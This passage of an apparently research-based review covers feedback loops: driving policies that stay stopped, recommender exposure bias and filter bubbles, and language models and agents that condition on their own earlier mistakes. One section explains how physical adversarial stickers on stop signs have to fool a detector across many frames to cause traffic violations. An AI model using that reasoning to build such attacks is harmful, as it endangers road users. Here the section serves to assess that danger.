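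*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had already described this trade-off. It found that a policy with less inertia uses more throttle, which makes it more likely to hit other cars. It therefore summed the two failure rates so that a method couldn't look better by trading one kind of failure for the other.

By May 2026, the best systems in Wang and colleagues' comparison completed about 70% of simulated routes without an infraction. These overall scores don't show how often a car failed to restart. Luo, Sheng and colleagues measured such behaviour separately in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026). They inserted a parked vehicle into reconstructed street scenes and had a pedestrian step out from behind it. A second version of each scene had the vehicle but no pedestrian. They scored whether the car slowed in advance,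 braked when the pedestrian appeared, stayed stopped and then drove on.

After each round of training, the researchers generated more examples of the conditions in which the policy still failed. Over five rounds, the share of scenes in which a policy called ReCogDrive planned a collision-free path rose from 39.0% to 76.5%. A version trained without the twin scenes reached 94.4%, but only because it braked indiscriminately, so a test that counted only collisions would have rated it higher.

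The detailed scores also showed that the policies had learned to slow before reaching the parked vehicle, as the demonstrator did in every scene, but their braking after the pedestrian appeared remained weak. These scores are open-loop because they come from plans at fixed moments. On a real vehicle, ReCogDrive passed safely in four of five attempts after training, compared with one of five before. If the training had made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in ten.

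*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the same month, reports that a driving policy had fewer collisions and completed more scenarios after training in a simulator that responds to its actions. In one comparison, the baseline policy braked only when a merging car was about to enter its path, and hit the car. The retrained policy adjusted its speed earlier.

### A correction that cancels the policy it should correct

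More training data weakens some shortcuts, but Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found one that no amount of data removes. They wanted to improve a large robot policy without retraining it. A person takes over when necessary, as in human-gated DAgger, but the takeovers train a small network instead of the large policy. The small network learns a correction to add to the large policy's command, and its training target is the person's action minus that command.

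If the small network receives the command it has to correct, it can learn to cancel that command. Suppose the large policy commands a movement of 10 mm and the person moves the arm 4 mm, so the small network's target is −6 mm. If the command had been 12 mm, the target would have been −8 mm. The small network can fit both targets by outputting 4 mm minus the command. Adding this output to the command always gives 4 mm, so the large policy no longer has any influence.

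Guo and colleagues proved that when the command is among the small network's inputs, learning the correction is the same problem as learning the person's whole action from scratch. The correction is the person's action minus the command, and the network can fit the second term perfectly by copying the command with its sign reversed. It must still learn the whole action from a few takeovers, in situations where a much larger model had already failed.

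Their solution is to withhold the command and give the correction network only the size of the commanded step. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large policy alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction network that received the command lowered the success rate to 40.0%, while adding one without the command raised it to 95.0%. In many of the failures with the command as an input, the gripper hovered over the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out. On a real arm that inserted plugs into sockets, two hours of human takeovers raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. Retraining the large policy on the same amount of human work raised it only to 20.0%.

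The proof doesn't rule out the same fault in a network that isn't given the command. The large policy computes its command partly from the same images, so a powerful enough correction network might reconstruct the command and cancel it. Guo and colleagues' network is small, which probably helps to prevent this.

### What the remedies cost

Hiding the past is the simplest remedy, but it also removes useful information, such as how fast the car ahead is moving, which a single image doesn't show. In five of Wen and colleagues' six tasks, policies with two frames did better than policies with one, despite the copying. Policies trained with the earlier frame randomly hidden did worse than policies always shown it in five of the six.

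Codevilla and colleagues kept the car's speed as an input but also trained the network to predict the speed from the image. This encouraged it to pick up visual cues such as traffic lights and free space. In the second town in new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

Wen and colleagues removed the leaked previous action from the policy's internal features. They trained a second network to recover that action from the features, and penalised the policy when the second network succeeded. Because consecutive actions are usually similar, removing all information about the previous action would also have removed much of what predicts the next one. They therefore gave the second network the next action too, so the penalty covered only what the features revealed about the previous action beyond what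 the next action already did. On a simulated two-legged walker, the average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. In tests with camera images, the improvement wasn't significant. The method needs no new demonstrations, but the designers must know in advance which variable is misleading.

*CausalVAD* (2026) removes a similar habit from a driving network by subtracting the part of its features associated with ordinary lane-keeping. The paper also tests for inertia by setting the speed input to zero or to 100 metres per second while keeping the images the same. A policy that relies on its speed input will follow the false value, but the paper reports that its planner was robust to it.

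When designers don't know which input is misleading, they can find it by experiment. De Haan and colleagues trained one policy to work with any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the task and kept those that earned the most reward. This took tens of runs on two simple control tasks. They could also ask an expert what to do in the situations where the policy's actions varied most between subsets. This needed far fewer answers than DAgger, but it didn't help in the Atari games. Because 30 inputs have about a billion subsets, the researchers had to assume that each input contributes independently. The method also needs inputs that represent separate things, such as speed and distance, which the pixels of an image don't.

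In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the system's starting state instead of questioning the expert. A starting state that researchers set can't result from an earlier action, so it helps to separate the inputs that cause the expert's actions from those that only accompany them. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that the expert used. They tested it on two simple control systems.

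DAgger did best on the walker when it had enough expert answers. It scored 701 with 100 answers and 2,170 with 1,000, while the method that removes the leaked action scored 1,296. With a real car, getting some of those answers would require situations too dangerous to create on purpose. Training in a closed-loop simulator avoids that danger and penalises standing still directly, but Zhou and colleagues' results show that it can reduce the number of stuck cars while increasing crashes.

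A simple monitor outside the policy can also end a standstill, even if the policy would never move the car again. In *CRRL* (2026), a simulated car that stays below 0.5 km/h for more than 50 steps counts as stalled. The system then considers a set of steering and throttle commands and chooses the one with the lowest estimated risk of collision. But a car waiting at a long red light would also count as stalled, so the monitor needs other evidence that the way is clear.

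### Attacks that have to last longer than one frame

An attacker can try to cause such errors, for instance with stickers that stop a detector from recognising a stop sign. Early studies mostly tested these attacks on single images, as *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) noted. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined whether these attacks also make a complete driving system break traffic rules.

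Fooling the detector on one frame is often not enough. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 32 m to stop. If its detector can normally recognise the sign from 60 m away, the attack has to hide the sign for the first 28 m, which takes two seconds, or 40 frames at 20 frames per second. If the frames were independent, an attack that works on 95% of them would hide the sign in all 40 only about 13% of the time, but neighbouring frames look alike, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on the next. However, the sign grows in the image as the car approaches, and a pattern that works at one size may fail at another.

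The 2023 study found two flaws in earlier attacks. Their designers had optimised them for a range of sign sizes that didn't match what a car sees as it approaches, and had ignored how the vehicle and the rest of the driving system respond. Correcting both flaws increased the rate of traffic violations by around 70%. Success against a detector is therefore a poor measure of danger. It can overstate the danger, because an attack that looks strong on single images may never change the car's behaviour, or understate it, because an attack designed for the whole approach can do much more harm.

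Inertia could make brief attacks more effective. A false obstacle that appears for half a second should cause only a short slowdown, because the next frames show an empty road. But if the car has stopped by then and its policy predicts standstill from low speed, it may stay stopped after the obstacle disappears. A test for this would have to continue after the attack ends and measure whether the car drives on.

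## A recommender that learns only from what it has shown

The car that stayed stopped at a green light had the evidence it needed in its camera image, but a recommender that wrongly stops showing an item gets no evidence of its mistake, because people can't click on an item they aren't shown.

Most modern recommenders score items such as films, products or news stories by how likely a user is to engage with them, then show the user the highest-scoring ones. The platform records what people click, buy or watch, and engineers retrain the model on those records, so each ranking shapes the data used for the next. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes one result, called exposure bias. A missing click may mean that the user wasn't interested or that the user never saw the item. If training treats both cases as lack of interest, leaving an item out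 lowers its score, which keeps it off later lists. Position bias adds to this, since items near the top of a list attract more clicks than equally good ones further down.

This loop can go wrong in two ways, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. The system's estimate of a user's taste may stay wrong while the taste stays the same, as when a reader would love a novel that the shop never offers. Or the taste itself may change, as when somebody who is offered only thrillers comes to want nothing else. The estimate is then correct, but partly because the system changed the user's taste. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* between a filter bubble, the limited selection that a system serves, and an echo chamber, the change in a user's interest through repeated exposure.

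### How a better item gets dropped

Suppose a news site has one slot to fill and knows from long experience that people click on item A 50% of the time. They would click on a new item, B, 60% of the time, but the site doesn't know this. It shows B as long as B's observed click rate is at least 50%, and drops it for good once the rate falls below that.

Let B's balance be its clicks minus its misses. It starts at zero, and the site drops B when it first reaches −1. Call the probability that the balance ever falls by one r. With probability 0.4, the first visitor doesn't click and B is gone. With probability 0.6, the visitor clicks, and the balance then has to fall by one twice, which happens with probability r². So

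r = 0.4 + 0.6r².

The solutions are 1 and 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and the smaller one applies because B gets more clicks than misses on average. This is the gambler's-ruin formula, which gives the chance that a gambler who wins more often than he loses still goes broke. The site loses the better item two times in three, and three fifths of those losses happen on the first showing. Afterwards nothing in the site's data looks wrong, because A keeps getting the expected clicks.

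The opposite mistake, overestimating an item, corrects itself. An item C that people click only 40% of the time may begin with a lucky run, but the site then keeps showing it, and its observed rate is certain to fall below one half eventually. An estimate that is too low gets no such correction because the site stops showing the item, so it makes sense to start too high. If the site credits B with five imaginary clicks, the balance has to fall by six before B disappears, and the probability of losing it drops to (2/3)^6, about 9%.

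This is called optimism, and its drawback is that bad items get the same credit. C's balance falls by 0.2 per showing on average, so the site drops it after about 30 showings instead of five. Each showing loses 0.1 expected clicks compared with showing A, so trying C loses three clicks instead of half a click. That loss is small if half of new items are as good as B. If 99 in 100 are like C, the extra trials lose about 250 clicks for each good item, and the site needs roughly 4,000 further requests to recover them.

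The site can also keep showing dropped items occasionally. If it shows B in 1% of requests, B needs five more showings on average to return to an observed rate of one half, which takes about 500 requests. In the two-state model, dropping an item permanently sets the recovery rate to zero, and occasional exploration raises it again. Exploration also causes a small but permanent loss, which is one click per thousand requests if the site shows C in 1% of them.

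Common algorithms explore most where they know least. An upper confidence bound, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each item's observed click rate. In the version that Jiang and colleagues used, the bonus is

√(2 ln f(t) / n), with f(t) = 1 + t(ln t)²,

where n is the number of times the system has shown the item and t is the time step. At step 1,000, the bonus is 1.47 for an item with ten showings and 0.21 for one with 500. An item with no clicks in ten showings would therefore still outrank one with 250 clicks in 500, and would keep doing so until it had failed about 40 times. Thompson sampling instead draws a random click rate for each item from the range that its record leaves plausible, and shows the items with the highest draws. Like several starting guesses in an image search, both methods make the outcome depend less on one early judgement.

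### Simulated users with fixed and changing tastes

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed, with ten new items arriving at every step. They compared four common kinds of recommender against random recommendations and an ideal system that knew each user's true tastes. To measure how alike two users had become, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen.

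When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the difference faded. When they retrained at every step on all the data so far, all four recommenders made users more alike than the ideal system did, and the effect kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less out of the recommendations also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbours. Chaney and colleagues suggest that homogenization pushes some people into worse choices. It's also possible that the model fitted these people badly, which would produce both the overlap and the lower utility.

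Jiang and colleagues let tastes change, and in their simplest model, interest in an item after each showing is (1 + k) times the previous interest plus a constant. This is the equation for errors that have a size, with 1 + k as the growth factor. Interest settles if k is slightly negative, as when people tire of a song, and diverges if k is positive. Jiang and colleagues also proved a more general result for interest that changes partly at random, in steps of limited size. If interest tends to rise when it's high and fall when it's low, it eventually moves towards one extreme or the other for as long as the system keeps showing the item.

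In one simulation, a system chose five of 100 items to show a user at each of 5,000 steps, and each showing changed the user's interest in that item by at most 0.01. Every method except random selection quickly narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to about five items. More accurate systems made the user's interests drift faster. A system that knew the user's current interests exactly caused faster drift than Thompson sampling, which caused faster drift than UCB. Adding a little random noise to the perfectly informed system sped up the drift, because the noise uncovered items whose appeal grew faster with exposure. Only larger amounts of noise slowed it.

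So the exploration that rescues item B can also hasten a change in taste. A steady supply of new items helped most in the simulation, since it limits how often the system shows any one of them. With UCB, drift nearly stopped even when the supply grew more slowly than time, whereas Thompson sampling needed it to grow in proportion to time.

In the theory and simulations, Jiang and colleagues assume the tendency that causes the drift. They didn't estimate k from real users, and they note that interest can't be observed directly, which makes it hard to check whether people behave this way.

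### Broader individuals in a narrower market

A recommender can make each person's choices more varied while concentrating the population's choices on the most popular items. Suppose three people each listen to only one artist, a different one each. The recommender introduces all three to the same hit singer, and each now divides their time equally between two artists. Everyone's listening is more varied, but the most popular artist's share has gone from a third to a half. The reverse can happen if the recommender leads people who all listened to the same hits towards separate niches.

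Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, looked for such effects using the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers. They trained each recommender on six months of real data, then simulated two years of purchases, retraining the recommender every month. For each purchase, a simulated customer either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently from a mix of popular, familiar and unknown products. The share of purchases that came from recommendations, called the adoption rate, ranged from 0 to 100%.

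Concentration was measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread equally over items and close to 1 when nearly all go to one item. Going from no adoption to full adoption lowered the average coefficient for individual customers by 11% with the recommender LightGCN and by 35% with another, NeuMF. Across all customers, concentration rose with most recommenders, and collective diversity fell by as much as 28% with LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items. The effects depended heavily on the algorithm. The overlap between customers' purchases rose by 110% with LightGCN but fell by 33% with NeuMF, which was also the most accurate system and left collective diversity about the same.

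The individual measure doesn't quite match the everyday meaning of diversity, because it counts only items the person has bought. Somebody who buys two products ten times each scores 0, which means perfectly even, while somebody who buys one product ten times and ten others once each scores 0.41, despite trying 11 products. A falling coefficient may therefore mean that people divide their purchases more evenly among the things they already buy.

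A second study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), tested eight recommenders on 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. With one of them, SpectralCF, the collective coefficient on Amazon rose from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Collective concentration changed much less on Last.fm. After two simulated years, individual consumption again tended to be more even at higher adoption, clearly on Last.fm but only mildly on Amazon.

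They also followed each simulation over time and found that individual consumption became steadily less even at every adoption rate. They conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. But the adoption rates they tested included zero, where nobody picks from the recommendations, so something else must be causing at least part of the narrowing. It may be the rule for independent choices, which favours popular and previously bought items. The measure of unevenness may also contribute. If it covers a person's whole history, it will tend to rise even when tastes are constant, because a short record contains too few purchases to show which items are favourites.

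Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing different adoption rates at the same point in time, and this comparison still shows the paradox. The evidence for a harmful loop is stronger at the collective level on Amazon, where higher adoption made concentration rise faster at first.

### Experiments with real audiences

Field experiments don't show a consistent effect on diversity either. In an experiment on a retail platform by Lee and Hosanagar (2018), cited by Barlacchi and colleagues, recommendations based on similar customers' purchases raised individual diversity but reduced collective diversity. An experiment on Spotify by Holtz and colleagues (2020) seems to show the reverse. Personalised recommendations made individuals' listening less diverse, according to Barlacchi and colleagues, but spread total consumption over more items, according to *Recommendation Quality and the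 Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026).

Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix at the time, analysed a much larger experiment on 8.56 million of its subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement engineers released. None of the changes was meant to favour titles of a particular popularity, but the improved system moved recommendations away from the top 5% of titles, mainly towards titles between the median and that top group. The sum of squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, so subscribers didn't simply reject the less popular titles.

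Their explanation is that a recommender falls back on popular titles when it has too little information about a better match. Improvements let it extract more from the same data, which helps moderately popular titles most. The least popular half of titles gained almost nothing, partly because there was too little data about them. Another reason, in Aridor and colleagues' model, is that few people would rank such titles first even with perfect information.

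The experiment shows that better learning inside the loop can reduce concentration. It doesn't show what the loop itself does, because both groups used systems trained on viewing that earlier recommendations had influenced. Assigning individual subscribers to groups may also hide part of the loop's effect. If both systems learn from a title's popularity among all subscribers, a self-reinforcing hit will affect both groups, and its effect will cancel out in the comparison.

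Experiments on political videos address changes in people's views more directly. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (PNAS, 2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four studies with 8,883 participants. In three of them, people began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each next video from four recommendations. The slanted version offered three videos on the same side as the one just watched and one from the other side, while the balanced version offered two of each. Participants watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average, and answered questions about their views a week before and immediately afterwards.

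Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often with the slanted recommendations than with the balanced ones, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Picking at random from the slanted recommendations would have shifted choices by about 12 points, so these results don't show that people developed a stronger preference for their own side. Their policy views barely changed, except in the third study, where conservatives became more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video did so by 0.05. In the fourth study, the researchers assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed the same. Across all four studies, they found no substantial effect on political attitudes.

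These results are good evidence against large, immediate effects on views about the two issues, but weaker evidence against a slow loop. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, so a shift of 0.005 per session would have gone unnoticed. Over 100 sessions, such shifts would add up to half the scale if they persisted, but whether they do is unknown. Jiang and colleagues' simulated user drifted through thousands of such small steps. The experimental site also followed a fixed rule and didn't retrain on what people watched, so it couldn't reproduce an estimate that stays wrong.

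Real effects may also be smaller because people have other sources of information and the systems can correct themselves. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Hosseinmardi and colleagues that many views of YouTube videos come from links on other sites. In another experiment by Hosseinmardi's group, automated accounts started with the viewing histories of real users and then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the earlier extremist viewing, so the recovery rate was high, at least for a user who starts watching different videos. A longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues, with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, found that nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

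### Getting evidence about items the system leaves out

The most direct remedy is to show some items at random, because their clicks then don't depend on the system's earlier estimates of them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of viewers' choices, not a live test, to estimate that fully random recommendations would reduce engagement on Netflix by 16% and hardly increase the diversity of what people watch. If the loss is proportional to the share randomized, randomizing 1% of recommendations would reduce engagement by about 0.16%. That is a little under half the gain in viewing time from the two months of improvements that Aridor and colleagues studied, although the two measures of engagement may differ.

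Random exposure helps less when recommendations change people's opinions. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple model in which an opinion between 0 and 1 moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each recommended item, and the system recommends 1 to anyone above one half and 0 to everyone else. If the fraction is a tenth, two people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 are at 0.06 and 0.94 after 20 recommendations. If one recommendation in five is random, the average recommendation is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 for the person above one half and 0.1 for the other. The opinions no longer reach the extremes, but most of the gap remains unless a run of random recommendations moves someone across the middle. In De Pasquale and colleagues' simulations, more randomness reduced both polarization and engagement.

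Reweighting makes better use of data a platform already has by dividing each click by the probability that the system would show that item to that user. Suppose a site has 100 jazz fans and 100 other visitors. A certain concert would get clicks from 90% of the fans and 30% of the others, so the true average is 60%. The system shows the concert to 90 fans, who click 81 times, and to ten others, who click three times. The observed click rate is 84%. Dividing each group's clicks by its probability of being shown the concert gives 81/0.9 + 3/0.1 = 120 clicks among 200 people, or the correct 60%.

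The correction is sensitive to chance because each click from the second group counts ten times. One more click would raise the estimate to 65%. The correction also fails if the system never shows the concert to the second group, since there are no clicks to reweight. Reweighting therefore needs some exploration and a record of how likely each item was to be shown. Chaney and colleagues recommend that platforms at least log information about the recommender in use alongside users' behaviour. In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, they found that weighting could both raise utility and reduce homogenization, but they gave no figures.

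Neither method brings back users who have left. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform starts with 495 users from one group and 505 from another. In each round, 40% of the first group and 50% of the second get a recommendation. The rest leave, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current size. On average, the first group's share falls from 49.5% to about 26% in ten rounds, so the platform has less and less data about the people it serves worst. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest showing more varied content to users whose preferences are uncertain, which improves both the data and the service.

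A method from control theory can guarantee exposure without fixing it for every request. The designer sets a target for each group of items, say 1,000 showings a week. The system tracks how far each group is behind schedule and adds a bonus to its items' scores in proportion to the shortfall. A group with 300 showings by midweek, when it should have 500, gets a bonus based on the missing 200, and the bonus disappears once the group catches up. Because the target covers the whole week, the system can do most of the catching up when interested users visit. If an item has its own target, rather than only sharing one with a large group, its shortfall grows while the ranking excludes it until the bonus makes it appear again, so its recovery rate can't stay at zero.

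Such targets can also protect creators of niche content, depending on how they are set. De Pasquale and colleagues imagine three creators and 210 users. The second creator is the favourite of only ten users, gets under 5% of recommendations and probably leaves. The best remaining option for those ten users then has a relevance of 0.2 instead of 0.9. A minimum exposure for every creator prevents this, but it also forces the system to show the third creator, whom nobody much likes. A minimum based on how relevant each creator's work is to users keeps the second creator without promoting the third.

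In that example, the designer knows the true relevance. A real recommender has to estimate it from past exposure, and those estimates may be wrong for exactly the items the minimum is meant to help. After one unlucky showing, item B has an observed click rate of zero, so a minimum based on observed relevance would give it no further showings, while a plain minimum would show it again.

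## A language model that reads its own earlier mistakes

A language model's mistakes become part of its input while it is still writing the same text, whereas a recommender's mistakes come back to it when engineers retrain it on its own records. Language models of this kind are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute each token from all the text so far, including their own. If a model misdates an 1851 treaty to 1815 in its second paragraph, the wrong date is part of the input for every later paragraph. An agent's input also contains its earlier actions and their results, so a failed command stays there for the rest of the task unless something removes it.

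### LeCun's argument against long outputs

In March 2023, Yann LeCun of New York University and Meta argued that autoregressive language models are doomed. He was speaking at *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, a debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, argues that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer out of the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This is the p^t baseline with tokens as steps. On the same slide, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

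If the formula is applied to tokens, the 69-step horizon at a 1% error rate would be only about 50 words. A model would need an error rate of 0.007% to have an even chance of producing 10,000 tokens without an error.

The argument shares the baseline's two assumptions, a constant error rate and no correction. LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

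The argument depends on what counts as an error. By the slide's definition, an answer that has left the set of correct answers can't return to it. A slip that the model corrects two lines later therefore never took the answer out of the set, so e may be far smaller than the rate of visible slips, and the argument includes no estimate of e. If every slip counts as an error, researchers can measure e, but the assumption that errors are never corrected is false.

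*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the constant rate. It argues that a few key tokens determine whether a long text holds together, and it gives them their own error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where k is the number of key tokens. Suppose 20 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are key, with an error rate of 1%, and the others have a rate of 0.001%. The answer is then correct 81% of the time. Unequal rates don't help by themselves, since a uniform rate with the same average also gives 81%. What matters is how k grows with length. For an answer ten times as long, the probability is 61% if the number of key tokens only doubles, but 12% if it also grows tenfold. So this reply works only if longer texts need proportionally fewer critical decisions, which seems likelier for a description than for a proof.

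Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumption that errors are permanent. Many models work with a checker, such as the program that verifies Lean proofs. When the checker rejects a step, the model can go back and try another. Miranda proposes testing whether a two-state model with a recovery rate fits data on success and length better than (1 − e)^n.

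A model can also recover from its mistakes without a checker. The method in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) lets a model return to a window of recent tokens and replace some of them. After extra training with this method, an 8-billion-parameter model scored about 10% higher, in relative terms, on reasoning and coding benchmarks than it did with standard sampling.

These replies make errors less damaging than the formula implies. But the formula can also underestimate the damage, because one error may make the next more likely.

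### A running sum with planted mistakes

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that accumulating errors explain only how a model can fail to carry out a plan, not whether it can make one. Sinha and colleagues built a task that tests only whether a model can carry out a plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At every turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running sum and writes the new sum without any reasoning. A turn counts as correct if the change from the previous sum is right, even if the previous sum was wrong, so a rising error rate means that the model is making new mistakes and not just carrying an old one forward.

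The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns, fewer than half of runs were still free of mistakes, even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn.

A longer context alone could cause this decline, since models often do worse with more text to read. To separate this effect from self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every past answer is correct, any decline since the first turn comes from the length of the context. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the wrong answers are responsible. The experiment found both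 effects. Harder problems in some runs can't explain the effect of wrong answers, because the experimenters planted the errors themselves.

Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this has the same origin as a model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which comes from learning to predict likely text. A history full of wrong sums is also a set of examples, and the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. The slot-machine player described by Ortega and colleagues made a similar mistake when it treated its own choices as evidence from an expert.

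The Qwen3 "thinking" models, which learned through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not self-condition in this task. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. Another is that the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Ordinary models continued to self-condition even when asked to reason step by step.

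Shortening the context also helped. Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the longer it kept the running sum correct. This works because the latest sum contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. With the same limit, an agent searching a house for a bowl would lose its record of which cupboards it had already opened.

Prompts that told models to check their earlier answers were less successful. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but re-adding the whole history at every turn used so many tokens that they ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. A majority vote among several answers gave only a small gain, perhaps because all the answers were based on the same faulty history.

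### Failed actions that stay in the transcript

An agent's mistakes usually produce an error message, which could help it do better. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the record of a failure helps or harms the agent on balance. The main tests used Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding a bowl. The agent had 20 turns per task and could write at most 256 tokens per turn.

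In ordinary runs, the agent succeeded 40.1% of the time when none of its actions failed, and 6.7% of the time when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of its history. Hard tasks could cause both the failed actions and the low success rate, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They stopped runs a quarter or halfway through and added one to three turns to the history, each with an invalid action and its error message. For comparison, they added neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The state of the house and the number of actions left were the same in every version. The table shows the change in the success rate, in percentage points.

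| Turns added | Failures, a quarter through | Neutral text, a quarter through | Failures, halfway | Neutral text, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

The failures lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text of equal length. This is good evidence that a recorded failure does harm even when it changes nothing in the world. But three failures did about as much extra harm as one, so these results show no sign that failures multiply each other's effect. With three added turns, about two thirds of the loss came from length alone.

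By contrast, deleting one failed turn from the history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. Deletion also shortens the context, so these gains combine both effects. The one-turn and two-turn results also come from different sets of runs, since only runs with at least two failures can have two deleted. Some of those runs may have been in a loop of invalid actions that the deletion interrupted.

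Wang and colleagues also compared larger models' runs with and without failed actions, but planted no failures. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of runs without a failed action and 33.3% of runs with one, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 78.1% and 27.8%. These gaps are weak evidence of how much a record of failures itself affects success. Qwen3-8B had a gap of 32 points in ordinary runs, but three planted failures lowered its success rate by at most 8.8 points, including the effect of length. Most of its gap probably reflects harder tasks and the turns that real failures use up, and the same may be true of the larger models.

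### Training an agent to fail less often

If recorded failures harm an agent, it should benefit from producing fewer of them. Reinforcement learning for such agents usually has the model attempt each task several times, then makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. When only the final result counts and all 16 attempts at a task fail, they get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them.

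Wang and colleagues added another score, the share of an attempt's actions that the environment could execute. Their method, Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping or TFAS, compares each score with the group's average, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, and mixes the results:

A = (1 − λ) · A_success + λ · A_valid.

For ALFWorld, λ was 0.17. If every attempt fails, an attempt with 18 valid actions out of 20 now ranks above one with 10 out of 20. The score applies to the whole attempt, so it doesn't identify which actions failed.

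After training on final results alone, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 31.2% of ALFWorld tasks. With TFAS it succeeded in 41.2%, and the share of its history taken up by failures fell from 8.7% to 2.8%. Adding the two scores before comparing attempts gave a success rate of only 33.6%, so how they were combined mattered. Three independent training runs of each method gave similar results.

Cleaner histories probably explain only part of the gain. The published shares imply that success also rose in runs without any failed action, from about 33% to 39%, so the model seems to have become better at the tasks in general. Training on final results for the same 23 steps didn't improve on the untrained model's 31.4%, so longer training might narrow the difference between the methods.

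In a chart-reading task, accuracy fell when λ was too large. A score for valid actions also discourages an agent from trying an action to find out whether it's possible, and some tasks require this kind of exploration.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that six small models became more likely to repeat a wrong tool call after the call and its error message appeared in their transcript. The models had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and worked in a simulated office, where they used tools for tasks such as looking up a contact. Gumaan chose a wrong call for each test case and measured how likely the model was to write it before and after the failure was recorded. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the wrong one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The model's most likely output matched the wrong call token for token in 19% of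 cases after the failure and in none before it.

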